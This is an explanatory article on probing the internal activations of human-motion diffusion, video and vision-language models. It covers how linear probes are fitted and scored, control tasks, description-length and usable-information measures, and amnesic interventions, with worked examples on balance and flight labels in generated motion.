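# Probing the Internal Representations of Human Motion, Video and Vision-Language Models

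## What is a probe, and what is there to read inside a model that is not a language model?

Probing tests what information a neural network holds partway through its computation. A researcher leaves the network unchanged, records the numbers it produces internally, and trains a much smaller model, called a probe, to predict a chosen property from those numbers alone. The property might be whether a pedestrian is in view in a picture, or whether both feet of a computer-generated figure are off the ground. If the probe predicts the property accurately on examples outside its training set, the recorded numbers carry that information in a form the probe can use, but the network itself may not rely on it.

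These networks are stacks of layers. Each layer combines its input numbers using weights fixed by training, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the result to the next layer. Most recent models of motion, video and images are transformers, which work on a sequence of vectors called tokens. A transformer layer takes in one vector per token and returns a new vector for each, called an activation. Inside each layer, an operation called attention mixes information between tokens, so the activation at one video frame's position may carry information about the whole clip.

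Probing is now closely associated with language models, but some early work on linear probes studied image models. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) took networks that sort photographs into categories and fitted a separate linear classifier, or probe, to the output of each layer. In ResNet-50, an image classifier with 50 layers, a probe on the raw pixels misclassified 99% of held-out images. The error fell to 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. Layers can't add information about the photograph that the pixels lack, but they can make that information easier for a linear classifier to use. Alain and Bengio give the example of a picture of a lion, where the raw bytes of the image file contain more information than the picture on the screen, but only the picture would help a person escape the lion.

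Language researchers had begun to use the same method. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) traces it to two 2015 studies that predicted grammatical and semantic properties from word vectors, and lists the image version as a concurrent proposal. Studies of translation systems and sentence vectors followed, along with most of the debate about what a probe score means. *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) recounts how linear probes meanwhile became a way to compare image encoders in computer vision. The present use of probes to study motion, video and vision-language models is therefore partly a return to their early use on image models.

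### Fitting a linear probe

*Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026), for example, studied models that turn a sentence such as "a person jumps forward" into a moving figure. One property it examined was balance, defined as how far the figure's centre of mass, adjusted for its velocity, lies inside or outside the area that the feet support.

Probing begins with labelled examples. Ghorbani generated four motions from each of 250 text prompts, for a total of 1,000 motions of 120 frames each, and computed the balance value for the frames in which a foot touches the ground. As the model generated each motion, the software saved the output of every layer, 512 numbers per frame. The usual tool for saving these outputs is a hook, a short function that copies a chosen layer's output each time that layer finishes running. *From Behavioral Performance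 to Internal Competence* (Sheta, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents VLM-Lens, a toolkit that packages such hooks for 16 base models that take both images and text.

The next decision is whether to keep tokens separate or combine them. Balance is a property of a single frame, so Ghorbani kept frames separate and used every fourth one, or 30 per motion. A property of the whole input, such as the answer to a question about a picture, needs a single vector per input. Sheta and colleagues obtained it by averaging the activations over all input tokens, which is called mean pooling. Pooling also keeps probes small. The first block of ResNet-50 returns a 28 by 28 grid with 256 numbers at each position, or about 200,000 numbers per image, and averaging over positions leaves 256. However, the average no longer records where in the picture, or when in the clip, anything was.

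Fitting then means choosing weights. For a numerical property the linear probe predicts

ŷ = w · a + b,

where a is the activation, w a vector of weights of the same length and b a constant. With 512 numbers per activation, the probe has 513 adjustable values. Ridge regression, which Ghorbani used, picks the w and b that minimise

Σ (yᵢ − w · aᵢ − b)² + λ‖w‖².

The first term is the squared error over the training examples. The second penalises large weights to keep the probe from fitting chance patterns in the training set. Researchers choose the strength of this penalty, λ, with a further check within the training data. For a property with several categories, the probe has one row of weights and one constant for each category, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities. Some researchers use a slightly larger probe. Sheta and colleagues use one that has two layers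 with 512 hidden units, which can pick up patterns that no weighted sum can express but also has more room to memorise.

A probe must be scored on examples it was not trained on. Sheta and colleagues trained on 80% of their data and tested on the other 20%. Ghorbani divided the prompts into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth, rotating which group was held out. The data had to be split by prompt rather than by motion because the four motions from each prompt resemble one another. If three of them were in the training set, the probe could score well on the fourth just by identifying the prompt.

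### Accuracy, R² and AUC

Accuracy is the share of correct answers. If a probe classifies 90 of 100 test images correctly, its accuracy is 0.90. To interpret that number, we compare it with the accuracy possible without using the model's internal representations. If half the images show a pedestrian, randomly guessing whether one is present gives an accuracy of 0.50 on average. If 95 of 100 frames show a figure on the ground, a probe that always answers "on the ground" reaches 0.95.

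For numerical properties the usual score is R², which compares the probe's squared error with that of a constant guess at the average:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)².

If four frames have true balance values of 2, 4, 6 and 8 cm, their average is 5 and the squared distances from it sum to 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. A probe that predicts 3, 4, 6 and 7 has squared errors of 1, 0, 0 and 1, so R² is 1 − 2/20 = 0.90. Perfect prediction gives an R² of 1, and predicting 5 every time gives 0. On held-out data, R² can fall below zero. For example, a probe that reversed the order and predicted 8, 6, 4 and 2 would have an R² of −3.

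AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, suits yes-or-no properties in which one answer is rare. It equals the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose two airborne frames score 0.9 and 0.4, and three grounded frames score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The airborne frame scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 whatever the proportion of positives. In Ghorbani's case, a linear probe reached an R² of 0.84 for balance and an AUC of 0.97 for flight when the model was only a fifth of the way through generating the motion. How that fraction is measured depends on how the model generates.

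### Motion models and diffusion sampling

*Human Motion Diffusion Model* (Tevet, Raab and colleagues, 2022) introduced MDM, the model behind those two figures. This text-to-motion model turns a sentence into a sequence of body poses. In the format that Ghorbani's experiment uses, each frame is a list of 263 numbers that give the speed of the body's root, the positions, velocities and rotations of the joints, and whether the feet touch the ground. A linear map turns each frame into one token of 512 numbers. One extra token carries the sentence, encoded by CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions. The tokens pass through eight transformer layers, and a last linear map turns each frame's token back into 263 numbers. Every activation except the extra token's can therefore be identified by its layer and its moment in the movement.

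MDM does not write the motion out from first frame to last. It is a diffusion model, and it works on all frames at once, starting from noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, describe the principle for images. During training, the procedure takes a real sample x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε:

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε.

The number ᾱₜ, between 0 and 1, determines how much of the sample remains at noise level t. It is close to 1 when t is small and close to 0 at the highest level, where xₜ is almost entirely noise. The network receives xₜ and t and learns to undo the mixing.

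Generation reverses this process, starting from pure noise and going down through the noise levels, of which there are 50 or 1,000 in the MDM versions that Ghorbani tested. At each denoising step, the network takes the current noisy input xₜ, the step number and the text, and estimates the finished motion. This is the clean estimate, x̂₀. The sampler then adds noise back to the estimate, slightly less than before, to produce the noisy input for the next step. In the 50-step model, "a fifth of the work" means step 10.

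MDM outputs the clean estimate directly. Many other diffusion models, including that of Ho and colleagues, predict the noise instead, and the clean estimate follows by solving the mixing equation for x₀:

x̂₀ = (xₜ − √(1 − ᾱₜ) · ε̂) / √ᾱₜ.

Suppose the true value is 2, the noise is 1 and ᾱₜ is 0.25. The noisy value is then 0.5 × 2 + 0.866 × 1 = 1.866. If the network predicts the noise as 0.8, the clean estimate is (1.866 − 0.693) / 0.5 = 2.35. An error of 0.2 in the noise becomes an error of 0.35 in the estimate, and it would become about 2 if ᾱₜ were 0.01. Early estimates from a noise-predicting model can therefore be rough even when the noise prediction is good. For images, Ho and colleagues found that predicting x₀ directly gave worse samples in their early experiments. Tevet and colleagues still chose to predict x₀, because having a clean motion at every step lets training penalise physical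 errors such as a planted foot that slides.

In the image models of Ho and colleagues, the large features of the picture appear in the clean estimate first and the details last. A diffusion model therefore has something to read at every step as well as at every layer. Ghorbani saved activations from six steps, eight layers and 30 frames, or 1,440 for each motion. MDM runs twice per step, once with the text and once without. To follow the text more closely, it extrapolates from the unconditioned estimate through the conditioned one, which is called classifier-free guidance. The two runs have different activations, so the experimenter has to choose which to record. Ghorbani recorded the run with the text.

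### Video models

A video transformer cuts its input into space-time patches, each a few pixels high and wide and often a few frames long, and turns each patch into a token. A token in MDM describes the whole body at one instant, but an object in a video has no token of its own. A falling ball, for example, occupies several patches and moves into others as it falls.

Two kinds of video model matter for probing. A video encoder turns a clip into vectors that other programs can use, for instance to recognise an action, but it does not generate video. A video diffusion model generates clips by the same denoising loop as MDM, but usually works on a compressed version of the video, called the latent. A separate network, the variational autoencoder (VAE), produces the latent and later decodes it into pixels. The noisy input and the clean estimate are then both latents. A researcher can measure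 the height of a foot directly in MDM's clean estimate, but with a video latent they have to decode the estimate into pixels first or train a readout for it.

### Vision-language models

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text. Most open VLMs run three components in sequence. A vision encoder divides the image into patches and computes a feature vector for each. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, divided into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, yields 256 vectors. A projector converts these vectors into visual tokens, which have the same format as the language model's word vectors. The language model then processes the visual and text tokens in one sequence and generates the answer token by token.

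Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built LLaVA, a simple and much-copied version. Its projector is a single matrix W, so that

H = W · Z,

where Z holds the image features from a CLIP encoder and H the visual tokens, each as long as a word vector in the language model. More recent accounts of the LLaVA design, in *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025), and *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), have a small multilayer network in place of the matrix. Training went in two stages. Liu and colleagues first adjusted only W, on 595,000 images with captions, and then W and the language model together, on 158,000 examples of instructions and answers. The vision encoder stayed frozen throughout. Only the words of the answer counted towards the training error, so nothing directly required the language model to predict a word at the position of a visual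 token.

This chain offers more places to probe than a language model does. If the encoder drops a detail, later components can only infer it from context. A detail may also survive the encoder but become hard to read after the projector, or reach the last layer but not appear in the answer. Theodoridis and colleagues probed all of these points in small VLMs, whose components vary considerably in relative size. InternVL3.5-2B has a projector of 12.6 million parameters between an encoder of about 300 million and a language model of 1.7 billion. Ovis2.5-2B has a language model of the same size, but its projector has 436 million parameters, about as many as its encoder.

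### Where the labels come from

Every probe needs labels. Ordinary photographs and videos come without a record of what is where or how fast it moves, so people have to annotate them, which can be expensive. Researchers often render their own material instead. Theodoridis and colleagues used CARLA, a driving simulator, to make sets of images that are identical except for one thing, such as the presence of a pedestrian. In a study of video diffusion models that Ghorbani discusses, Kneifl and colleagues (2026) added noise to simulated videos and probed the model while it processed them. Simulation makes the labels reliable, but they describe clips that the model did not generate.

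Motion data avoid this trade-off. A generated motion consists of joint positions, from which a short program can compute the height of the lowest foot, the speed of the body or the path of its centre of mass, with no annotator and no measurement error. The same program works on MDM's estimate of the clean motion at any denoising step, so a probe's prediction can be compared with the value already present in the unfinished motion. Researchers must still choose the definitions, however. Ghorbani's first rule for "airborne" was based only on the feet, so it counted crawling and hovering as flight.

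## What does a successful probe show, and what does it leave open?

Suppose a linear probe uses the activations in one layer of a motion model to predict whether the figure will be airborne in a given frame of the finished motion. On new prompts, it is right 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A researcher might draw any of four conclusions from this result, and each needs different evidence.

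| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The property is decodable from the activations | A held-out score that guessing, or recognising the example, can't explain |
| It is easy to decode | A good score from a small probe or from few training examples |
| The model computed it | A better score than the same kind of probe gets from the model's input, and from the same network with random weights |
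| The model uses it | A change in the model's output after someone removes or alters the property in the activations |

Researchers developed most of these tests on language models between 2019 and 2021, so the original results concern words and grammar.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe learns from its training data, so part of its score may come from that learning rather than from anything the model computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019) studied this problem in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using part-of-speech tagging, the task of labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on. They trained probes on ELMo, an early language model that gives each word a vector that depends on the rest of the sentence. A probe that tags 97% of words correctly may have read the part of speech from the vector, or it may have used the vector only to identify the word and then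 recalled the usual tag for that word from training.

Hewitt and Liang built a control task to measure how much a probe can memorise. They assigned each distinct word a random tag and used it for every occurrence, so "dog" might always be tagged as an adverb. These tags don't depend on grammar, so a probe can only learn them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

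A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real part-of-speech tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The hidden layer added 0.1 points on the real tags and more than 20 on the random ones. On a harder task, finding the word on which each word depends grammatically, the larger probe did slightly better with random labels (93.0%) than with real ones (92.3%). Dropout, the usual way to restrain such probes, barely helped on the tagging task, but shrinking the hidden layer to 10 units raised selectivity to 16.6 points while accuracy stayed at 97.2%.

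Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. The linear probe's higher accuracy on ELMo's first contextual layer (97.2%, against 96.6% on the second) suggests that the first layer represents parts of speech better, but the probe was less selective there (26.0, against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang attribute this to the first layer being closer to the original word vectors, which makes it easier for a probe to identify the word and rely on its identity.

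Outside grammar, the experimenter must choose what replaces the word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts the method to activations recorded while a language model reasons in writing. Its probes predict whether copying an activation into another run recovers the right answer. Copying works more often with activations from early in the reasoning, so a probe could score well just by detecting the position. One control therefore gives all activations at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position. All 50 probes scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.28 AUC for one model and 0.26 for the other. For motion data, the obvious choices are the prompt and the frame number.

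### Description length

Selectivity still depends on which probe the researcher picked. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, replaced accuracy with a measure that includes how much effort the probe needs to learn the labels. Imagine a sender who has the activations and their labels, and must transmit the labels in as few bits as possible to a receiver who has only the activations. If both have a probe that assigns probability p to the correct label, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.15 bits when p is 0.9. But the receiver does not start with the probe, so the total must also include the bits needed to convey it.

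Voita and Titov calculate this total in two ways. The online code sends the labels in blocks. The first block goes without any probe, at log₂ K bits per label for K categories. Sender and receiver then train identical probes on the labels sent so far, use them to encode the next block, and retrain. The length is

L = t₁ · log₂ K − Σᵢ log₂ pᵢ(labels in block i + 1 | their activations),

where t₁ is the number of labels in the first block and pᵢ the probe trained on all blocks up to the i-th.

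Suppose 100 yes-or-no labels are encoded in blocks of 10, 30 and 60. The first block takes 10 bits. With one representation, the probe gives the correct labels a probability of 0.9 after 10 examples and 0.95 after 40, so the remaining blocks take 4.6 and 4.4 bits, for a total of 19. With another representation, the probability is only 0.6 after 10 examples but also reaches 0.95 after 40, for a total of 37 bits. The final probes are equally good, but training the second one took more data.

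The variational code sends the probe's weights explicitly:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − E[Σᵢ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ)].

Here α is a distribution over weights that sender and receiver agree on in advance, β is the distribution fitted to the data, and the expectation averages over weights drawn from β. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far β differs from α, and so how many bits it takes to send the weights. A weight takes few bits to send if its exact value matters little.

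Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment with a probe that has two hidden layers. Each cell below gives the value for the real tags first and the value for the random tags second. The lengths come from the variational code.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy (%) | Codelength (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (word vectors) | 93.7 / 96.3 | 163 / 267 |
| 1 | 97.5 / 91.9 | 85 / 470 |
| 2 | 97.3 / 89.4 | 103 / 612 |

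Layer 0 encodes random tags better than real ones when measured by accuracy, but worse when measured by codelength, because the probe needs many more weights to store the random tags. The accuracy result held in eight of ten probe designs, and the codelength result held in all ten. The variational method also removes units that the probe doesn't need. On layer 1, it shrank the probe's two 1,000-unit hidden layers to 55 and 35 units for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the random ones.

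### Should a probe be simple or strong?

Hewitt and Liang treat a probe's capacity to memorise as something to limit. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue that researchers should use the best-performing probe they can train, however complex. They define probing as estimating mutual information,

I(Y; R) = H(Y) − H(Y | R),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label Y in bits and H(Y | R) is what remains for an ideal observer who sees the representation R. Nobody can compute H(Y | R) directly. But the average cost of the labels under a trained probe q, written H_q(Y | R), can never fall below it, so

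I(Y; R) ≥ H(Y) − H_q(Y | R).

A better probe brings the right-hand side closer to the true value. Under this definition, it doesn't matter whether the probe has "learned the task" or the representation "encodes" it. Pimentel and colleagues also point out that a lookup table with no learned weights solves the control task almost perfectly, and that memorising words is a normal part of knowing a language.

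*Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises a further objection to control tasks. Its probe, which works by prompting the language model, scored 74.48% on random tags, about 20 points below its score on real ones. By this measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. A high score on random tags is not necessarily due to the probe alone, since the activations may encode each word's identity in a form the probe can easily use.

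The argument for strong probes has an awkward consequence. The data-processing inequality states that no function t of some data X can carry more information about Y than X does:

I(Y; t(X)) ≤ I(Y; X).

A sentence determines the vectors that BERT, another language model, produces for it. Two different sentences practically never produce the same vectors, so an ideal observer could also recover the sentence from its vectors. The vectors therefore carry exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. Pimentel and colleagues accept this argument and conclude that a perfect probe would reveal facts about language but nothing about the representation. They suggest that many researchers had in mind how easily information can be extracted, but Pimentel and colleagues knew of no settled definition of this ease.

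In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) instead conclude from the same inequality that mutual information is the wrong target. Giving every sentence its own arbitrary integer would preserve as much mutual information as BERT does, but hardly anyone would call the integers as useful a representation.

### Usable information and the exclusive-or

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a definition that fits this intuition. They first fix a family V of allowed readouts, for instance all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average cost that any readout in the family can reach:

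H_V(Y | X) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f[X](Y)].

Here f[X](Y) is the probability that readout f gives the true label after seeing X. Usable information is the reduction in cost from seeing X at all:

I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X),

where ∅ means that the readout sees no input. If V contains every possible function, this is ordinary mutual information. With linear readouts and squared error, it equals R² multiplied by the variance of the label. Xu and colleagues illustrate the difference with an encrypted message. Decrypting it adds nothing in Shannon's sense, since an observer with unlimited computing power could already read it, but it greatly increases what a reader can use.

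The exclusive-or of two bits shows the same thing with only four possible inputs. Let a and b each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let y be 1 when exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. Suppose a network layer computes h₁ = max(0, a + b) and h₂ = max(0, a + b − 1).

| a | b | y | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ − 2h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
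| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Consider a linear probe on the raw bits. When a is 0, y averages one half, and when a is 1, y also averages one half. The same holds for b. The best weights are therefore zero, the probe predicts 0.5 every time, and R² is 0. A linear classifier fitted to minimise cost likewise assigns a probability of one half to every case. It pays 1 bit per label, as it would without any input, so the linearly usable information is 0 bits. (A straight line can still put three of the four cases on the right side, so a classifier chosen for accuracy alone could score 75%.)

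After the layer, the weighted sum h₁ − 2h₂ equals y in every row, so R² is now 1 and the linearly usable information has risen to 1 bit. The mutual information with y is 1 bit both before and after the layer. The information about the input pair has even fallen, from 2 bits to 1.5, because (0, 1) and (1, 0) now produce the same output.

Pimentel and colleagues are therefore right that processing adds no information, but a linear probe can still detect a real change. A probe with one hidden layer would read y perfectly from the raw bits, so it would show no difference between the input and the layer. A claim about what a representation makes available is therefore incomplete unless it names the family of probes used. Later in 2020, Pimentel and a different group of colleagues proposed a practical compromise, which is to report accuracy across a range of probe complexities. Unlike description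 length, usable information doesn't account for how much training data a probe needs.

### Did the model compute the property?

In the exclusive-or example, the layer clearly computed the property being probed. In a large network, a rise in probe score between input and layer is weaker evidence of this, because even an untrained layer mixes its inputs and transforms them nonlinearly. Voita and Titov compared trained ELMo with a copy that had random weights above the word vectors. On a second set of part-of-speech labels, a probe scored 91.3% on the word vectors, 95.7% on the random network's first contextual layer, and 97.8% on the trained network's. About two thirds of the gain over the word vectors therefore came from mixing each word with its neighbours, without any training of the upper layers. The codelengths, in the same order, were 483, 273 and 209 kilobits.

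Subtracting the score of a baseline, such as the input, can also hide what a representation adds when the two hold different parts of the answer. Suppose a label has four equally likely values, written as two bits, and the baseline holds only the first bit while the representation holds only the second. Each gives 1 bit of usable information, so the difference is zero and the representation appears to add nothing, even though a probe given both gets 2 bits.

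Conditional probing, the method of Hewitt and colleagues, measures that addition. It trains one probe on the baseline joined to the representation and another on the baseline joined to a vector of zeros, and takes the difference in performance:

gain = Perf([B; R]) − Perf([B; 0]).

With average cost in bits as the performance measure, the gain estimates the conditional usable information

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R).

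It equals 1 bit in the four-valued example. Hewitt and colleagues used the method to settle the earlier question about ELMo's layers. Usable information about the part of speech fell from 0.20 bits in the first layer to 0.16 in the second when they subtracted the word-vector baseline, but only from 0.22 to 0.20 when they conditioned on the word vectors. In RoBERTa, a language model with twelve contextual layers, part-of-speech information missing from the word vectors also lasted into much deeper layers than subtraction suggested. Conditioning did not change the results for names of people and places or for sentiment.

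The choice of baseline determines what the gain means. With the model's input as the baseline, it measures what the network has made newly accessible, while Ghorbani uses a motion model's clean estimate as the baseline to test whether the layers hold anything that the model does not already show. For numerical properties, Ghorbani relates the gain in R² to information. If the readouts predict a normal distribution around their estimate,

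I_V(R → Y | B) = ½ log₂[(1 − R²_B) / (1 − R²_{B,R})],

where R²_B is the best score from the baseline and R²_{B,R} the best from both. A rise from 0.80 to 0.84 then corresponds to 0.16 bits and a rise from 0.20 to 0.24 to 0.04 bits, so equal gains in R² can stand for quite different amounts of information.

### How much of the activation is about the property?

The methods so far all predict a property from activations. *Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) reverses the direction with an encoding probe, a technique long familiar in neuroscience. The probe predicts the activation from known features, such as the speaker's identity, the speech sound and the word's grammatical role. The experimenter then drops one group of features, refits the probe and records how much the unexplained variance in the activation (1 − R²) rises. The rise is what those features contribute beyond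 all the others.

This solves a problem with comparing ordinary probes. In wav2vec2, a speech model with 12 transformer layers, probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer. Because the tasks differ in difficulty, these scores cannot show which property shapes the activations more. If an activation consisted of 100 equally variable numbers, one identifying the speaker and 99 describing the sound, a probe could identify the speaker perfectly from 1% of the variance. Shen and colleagues found a similar pattern in wav2vec2 and in a version trained further for speech recognition. Sound features contributed more to the activations than the speaker did, although the speaker was easy to decode.

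A third version, trained further to identify speakers, showed the clearest contrast. In its top layers, removing speaker identity from the features left almost all of the variance in the activations unexplained, while removing the speech sounds made almost no difference. Yet an ordinary probe could still read the speech sounds from those layers at well above the baseline. Shen and colleagues also addressed the old suspicion that grammar probes only recognise words. In both BERT and the speech models, grammatical features helped to rebuild the activations even when word identity was already included, though word identity contributed more.

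These rankings depend on the feature list. A group with more numbers, or more detailed ones, has more chances to explain variance, so Shen and colleagues advise caution in comparing groups. Their probe is also linear. It would be straightforward to apply to a motion model, since a program can compute many features for every frame, but even if a feature explained a large share of the variance, that would not show that the model uses it.

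### Does the model use the property?

Showing use requires an intervention. Amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced for language models in 2021, removes a property from the activations and measures how the model's behaviour changes. The simplest way to remove a linearly readable property is to take the probe's weight vector w and subtract from each activation a its component along w:

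a′ = a − (w · a / ‖w‖²) w.

The original probe can then no longer separate the examples. A newly trained probe may still find the property along another direction, so the experimenter repeats the removal until linear probes do no better than guessing. The experimenter then runs the rest of the network on the altered activations. If the output gets worse, the network was probably relying on something in the removed directions.

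If erasing a probe's direction changes a model's output, the model may still not have been relying on the property itself. Jumping figures often raise their arms, so the direction for "airborne" may overlap with the direction for "arms raised". If the cosine between them is 0.6, removing the first shortens the second to 0.8 of its length. The output could then change because the removal weakened the information about the arms. Removing the same number of random directions is a weak control. A random direction in a 512-dimensional space usually carries little variance, so removing it does less harm. A stronger control removes directions that carry as much variance as the probe's, and uses further probes to check which other properties the removal damaged. Steering also tests whether the model uses a property, but it pushes activations along the direction instead of erasing it.

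An unchanged output is also ambiguous, because the model may still use the property. If an activation contains the two raw bits of the exclusive-or example, a linear probe for y fails and the removal procedure removes nothing, but the next layer can still compute y and use it. The model may also hold a second copy of the property at another token, which the intervention doesn't affect.

*Modality Collapse as Mismatched Decoding* (Billa, 2026) reports what looks like information that is decodable but unused. In language models that also accept speech and images, linear probes decode speaker identity, emotion and visual attributes at every layer, at 3 to 55 times the chance level. Yet removing 64–71% of the variance specific to speech or images lowered the model's loss (its average prediction error). Billa attributes this to a text-trained decoder that never learned to use the directions that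 carry this variance. Because the loss is an average, the model could still use some of the removed information for particular questions.

### When a probe fails

A probe that performs at chance shows that one kind of readout, trained on a certain amount of data, failed to detect the property in one version of the activations. The property may still be present in a form that this kind of readout cannot detect, as with the exclusive-or. Esmati and colleagues (2026), whose work Ghorbani discusses, found that a linear probe on a diffusion model's compressed video could not distinguish physically plausible clips from impossible ones. When Ghorbani first computed the size of the local change from frame to frame, a fixed operation with no training, a linear readout of the result picked the plausible clip in 78% of pairs.

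The training set may also be too small. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT's vectors with those of fastText, which gives each word the same vector in every sentence. In theory, BERT's vectors contain at least as much information as fastText's, because the word can be recovered from them. But in six of the eleven languages tested, including Turkish and Finnish, the probes extracted no more information about parts of speech from BERT than from fastText, and usually less. Pimentel and colleagues attribute this to the mapping being hard to learn from limited data. Retraining the probe on increasingly large portions of the data helps detect this problem. If the score is still rising when all the data have been used, a low score is only weak evidence that the representation lacks the information.

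A probe may also fail because pooling has already removed the property. For example, suppose two clips show a ball moving along the same path in opposite directions. If each token records only the ball's current position, mean pooling gives the same vector for both clips, and no probe can recover the direction. Averaging does keep the direction if an earlier layer has already combined the frames and encoded it in each token. When a probe fails after pooling, the researcher should therefore try again on the separate tokens, or with a probe that learns how much weight to give each one.

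## What do human motion models represent about the body and its movement?

Researchers were looking inside motion models two years before Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks. *Deep representation learning for human motion prediction and classification* (Bütepage, Black and colleagues, 2017) trained networks to predict the next 1.7 seconds of a movement from the previous 1.7. The training data came from motion capture, which records the positions of a person's joints in every frame. Each input held 7,200 numbers, the three coordinates of 24 joints over 100 frames, and the network compressed them into a middle layer of 100 units.

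To find out what a single unit responded to, they borrowed the spike-triggered average from neuroscience. They averaged the input poses, weighted by the unit's activity, and counted only moments when its output exceeded 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some units followed the rotation or posture of the whole body, and others the movement of one limb. Such averages can mislead, because a unit that is active when either the left or the right arm is raised would produce an average figure with both arms half raised.

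Bütepage and colleagues also followed the middle layer's activity over time, after reducing it to three smooth curves. When a person turned, the activity followed a path that came closer to a full circle the further they turned. A walk in a figure of eight produced two loops, and walking stayed well apart from boxing and waving. They then trained a small classifier on each layer to recognise nine actions, a method now called probing. In the network that groups joints into limbs and limbs into a body, the classifier reached 77% on an early layer, 73% on the middle layer and 69% on a late one. It reached 76% on the raw joint positions and 73% on 75 numbers from principal component analysis, a standard linear compression. The actions were therefore hardly any easier to recognise from the network's layers than from its input. This early work is now mainly of historical interest, because its networks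 do not generate movement from text and its only labelled property was the type of action.

### Physical labels from joint positions

Ghorbani tested physical properties instead, using three trained models. Two are the 50-step and 1,000-step versions of MDM. These also differ in other training settings, so a difference in their results can't be attributed to the number of steps alone. The third is MotionDiffuse, which also has eight layers and 512 numbers per activation. Unlike MDM, it predicts the noise rather than the finished motion, feeds the text into every layer and uses no classifier-free guidance. All three learned from HumanML3D, a collection of captioned motion capture.

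Each model generated its 1,000 motions three times with different random seeds, for 9,000 in total across all models. Ghorbani wrote 64 of the 250 prompts and took the other 186 from HumanML3D's test captions. Few of the resulting motions contained a jump, so he later added 245 prompts describing jumps, hops, leaps and skips, which gave another 2,940 motions per model.

Ghorbani's program calculates the centre of mass as a weighted sum of the body segments' positions. Each segment's position is the midpoint between the joints at its ends, and its weight is its standard share of the body's mass. A joint counts as in contact with the floor if it barely moves between frames and is lower than 12 cm for an ankle or 6 cm for a toe. The support region is the smallest convex shape on the floor that encloses the joints in contact, widened by 4 cm.

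Static balance is the distance from the centre of mass, projected onto the floor, to the edge of this region, counted as positive inside. A moving body also carries momentum, so dynamic balance uses the extrapolated centre of mass:

XCoM = c + v / ω₀, with ω₀ = √(g / h).

Here c is the horizontal position of the centre of mass, v its horizontal velocity, g the acceleration of gravity (9.81 m/s²) and h the median height of the centre of mass. If h is 0.9 m, ω₀ is 3.3 per second, and the extrapolated centre of mass of a figure walking at 1.2 m/s is 1.2 / 3.3 = 0.36 m ahead of the actual one. In normal walking, this point leaves the support region during every step and the next footfall brings it back, so a negative margin does not indicate a fall. Ghorbani treats the margin as a continuous quantity. In one generated walk, it ranged from 9 cm inside the support region to 90 cm outside.

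A frame is "in flight" when neither foot counts as touching the floor. A foot must be nearly still to count, so a figure with both feet sliding along the floor is also labeled in flight. The stricter label "airborne" requires every foot joint to be above its contact height and the knees, wrists and pelvis to be more than 15 cm from the floor.

For airborne stretches of at least 0.2 seconds, physics offers a direct test. Once a body has left the ground, its centre of mass follows a parabola whatever the arms and legs do. Ghorbani fits

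height(t) = a₀ + a₁t + a₂t²

to the centre of mass, and the fall rate is −2a₂, which should equal 9.81 m/s². Suppose a jump lasts 0.4 seconds and every second frame gives these heights:

| Time (s) | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height (m) | 1.00 | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.14 | 1.00 |

The least-squares parabola is 1.00 + 1.89t − 4.71t². The figure takes off at 1.89 m/s and accelerates downward at 2 × 4.71 = 9.4 m/s², slightly less than the 9.8 m/s² of real gravity. If the heights were 1.00, 1.00, 1.01, 1.00 and 1.00 m, the same fit would give a downward acceleration of 0.3 m/s². Ghorbani would label this motion as floating, because the threshold for an airborne stretch is 2 m/s².

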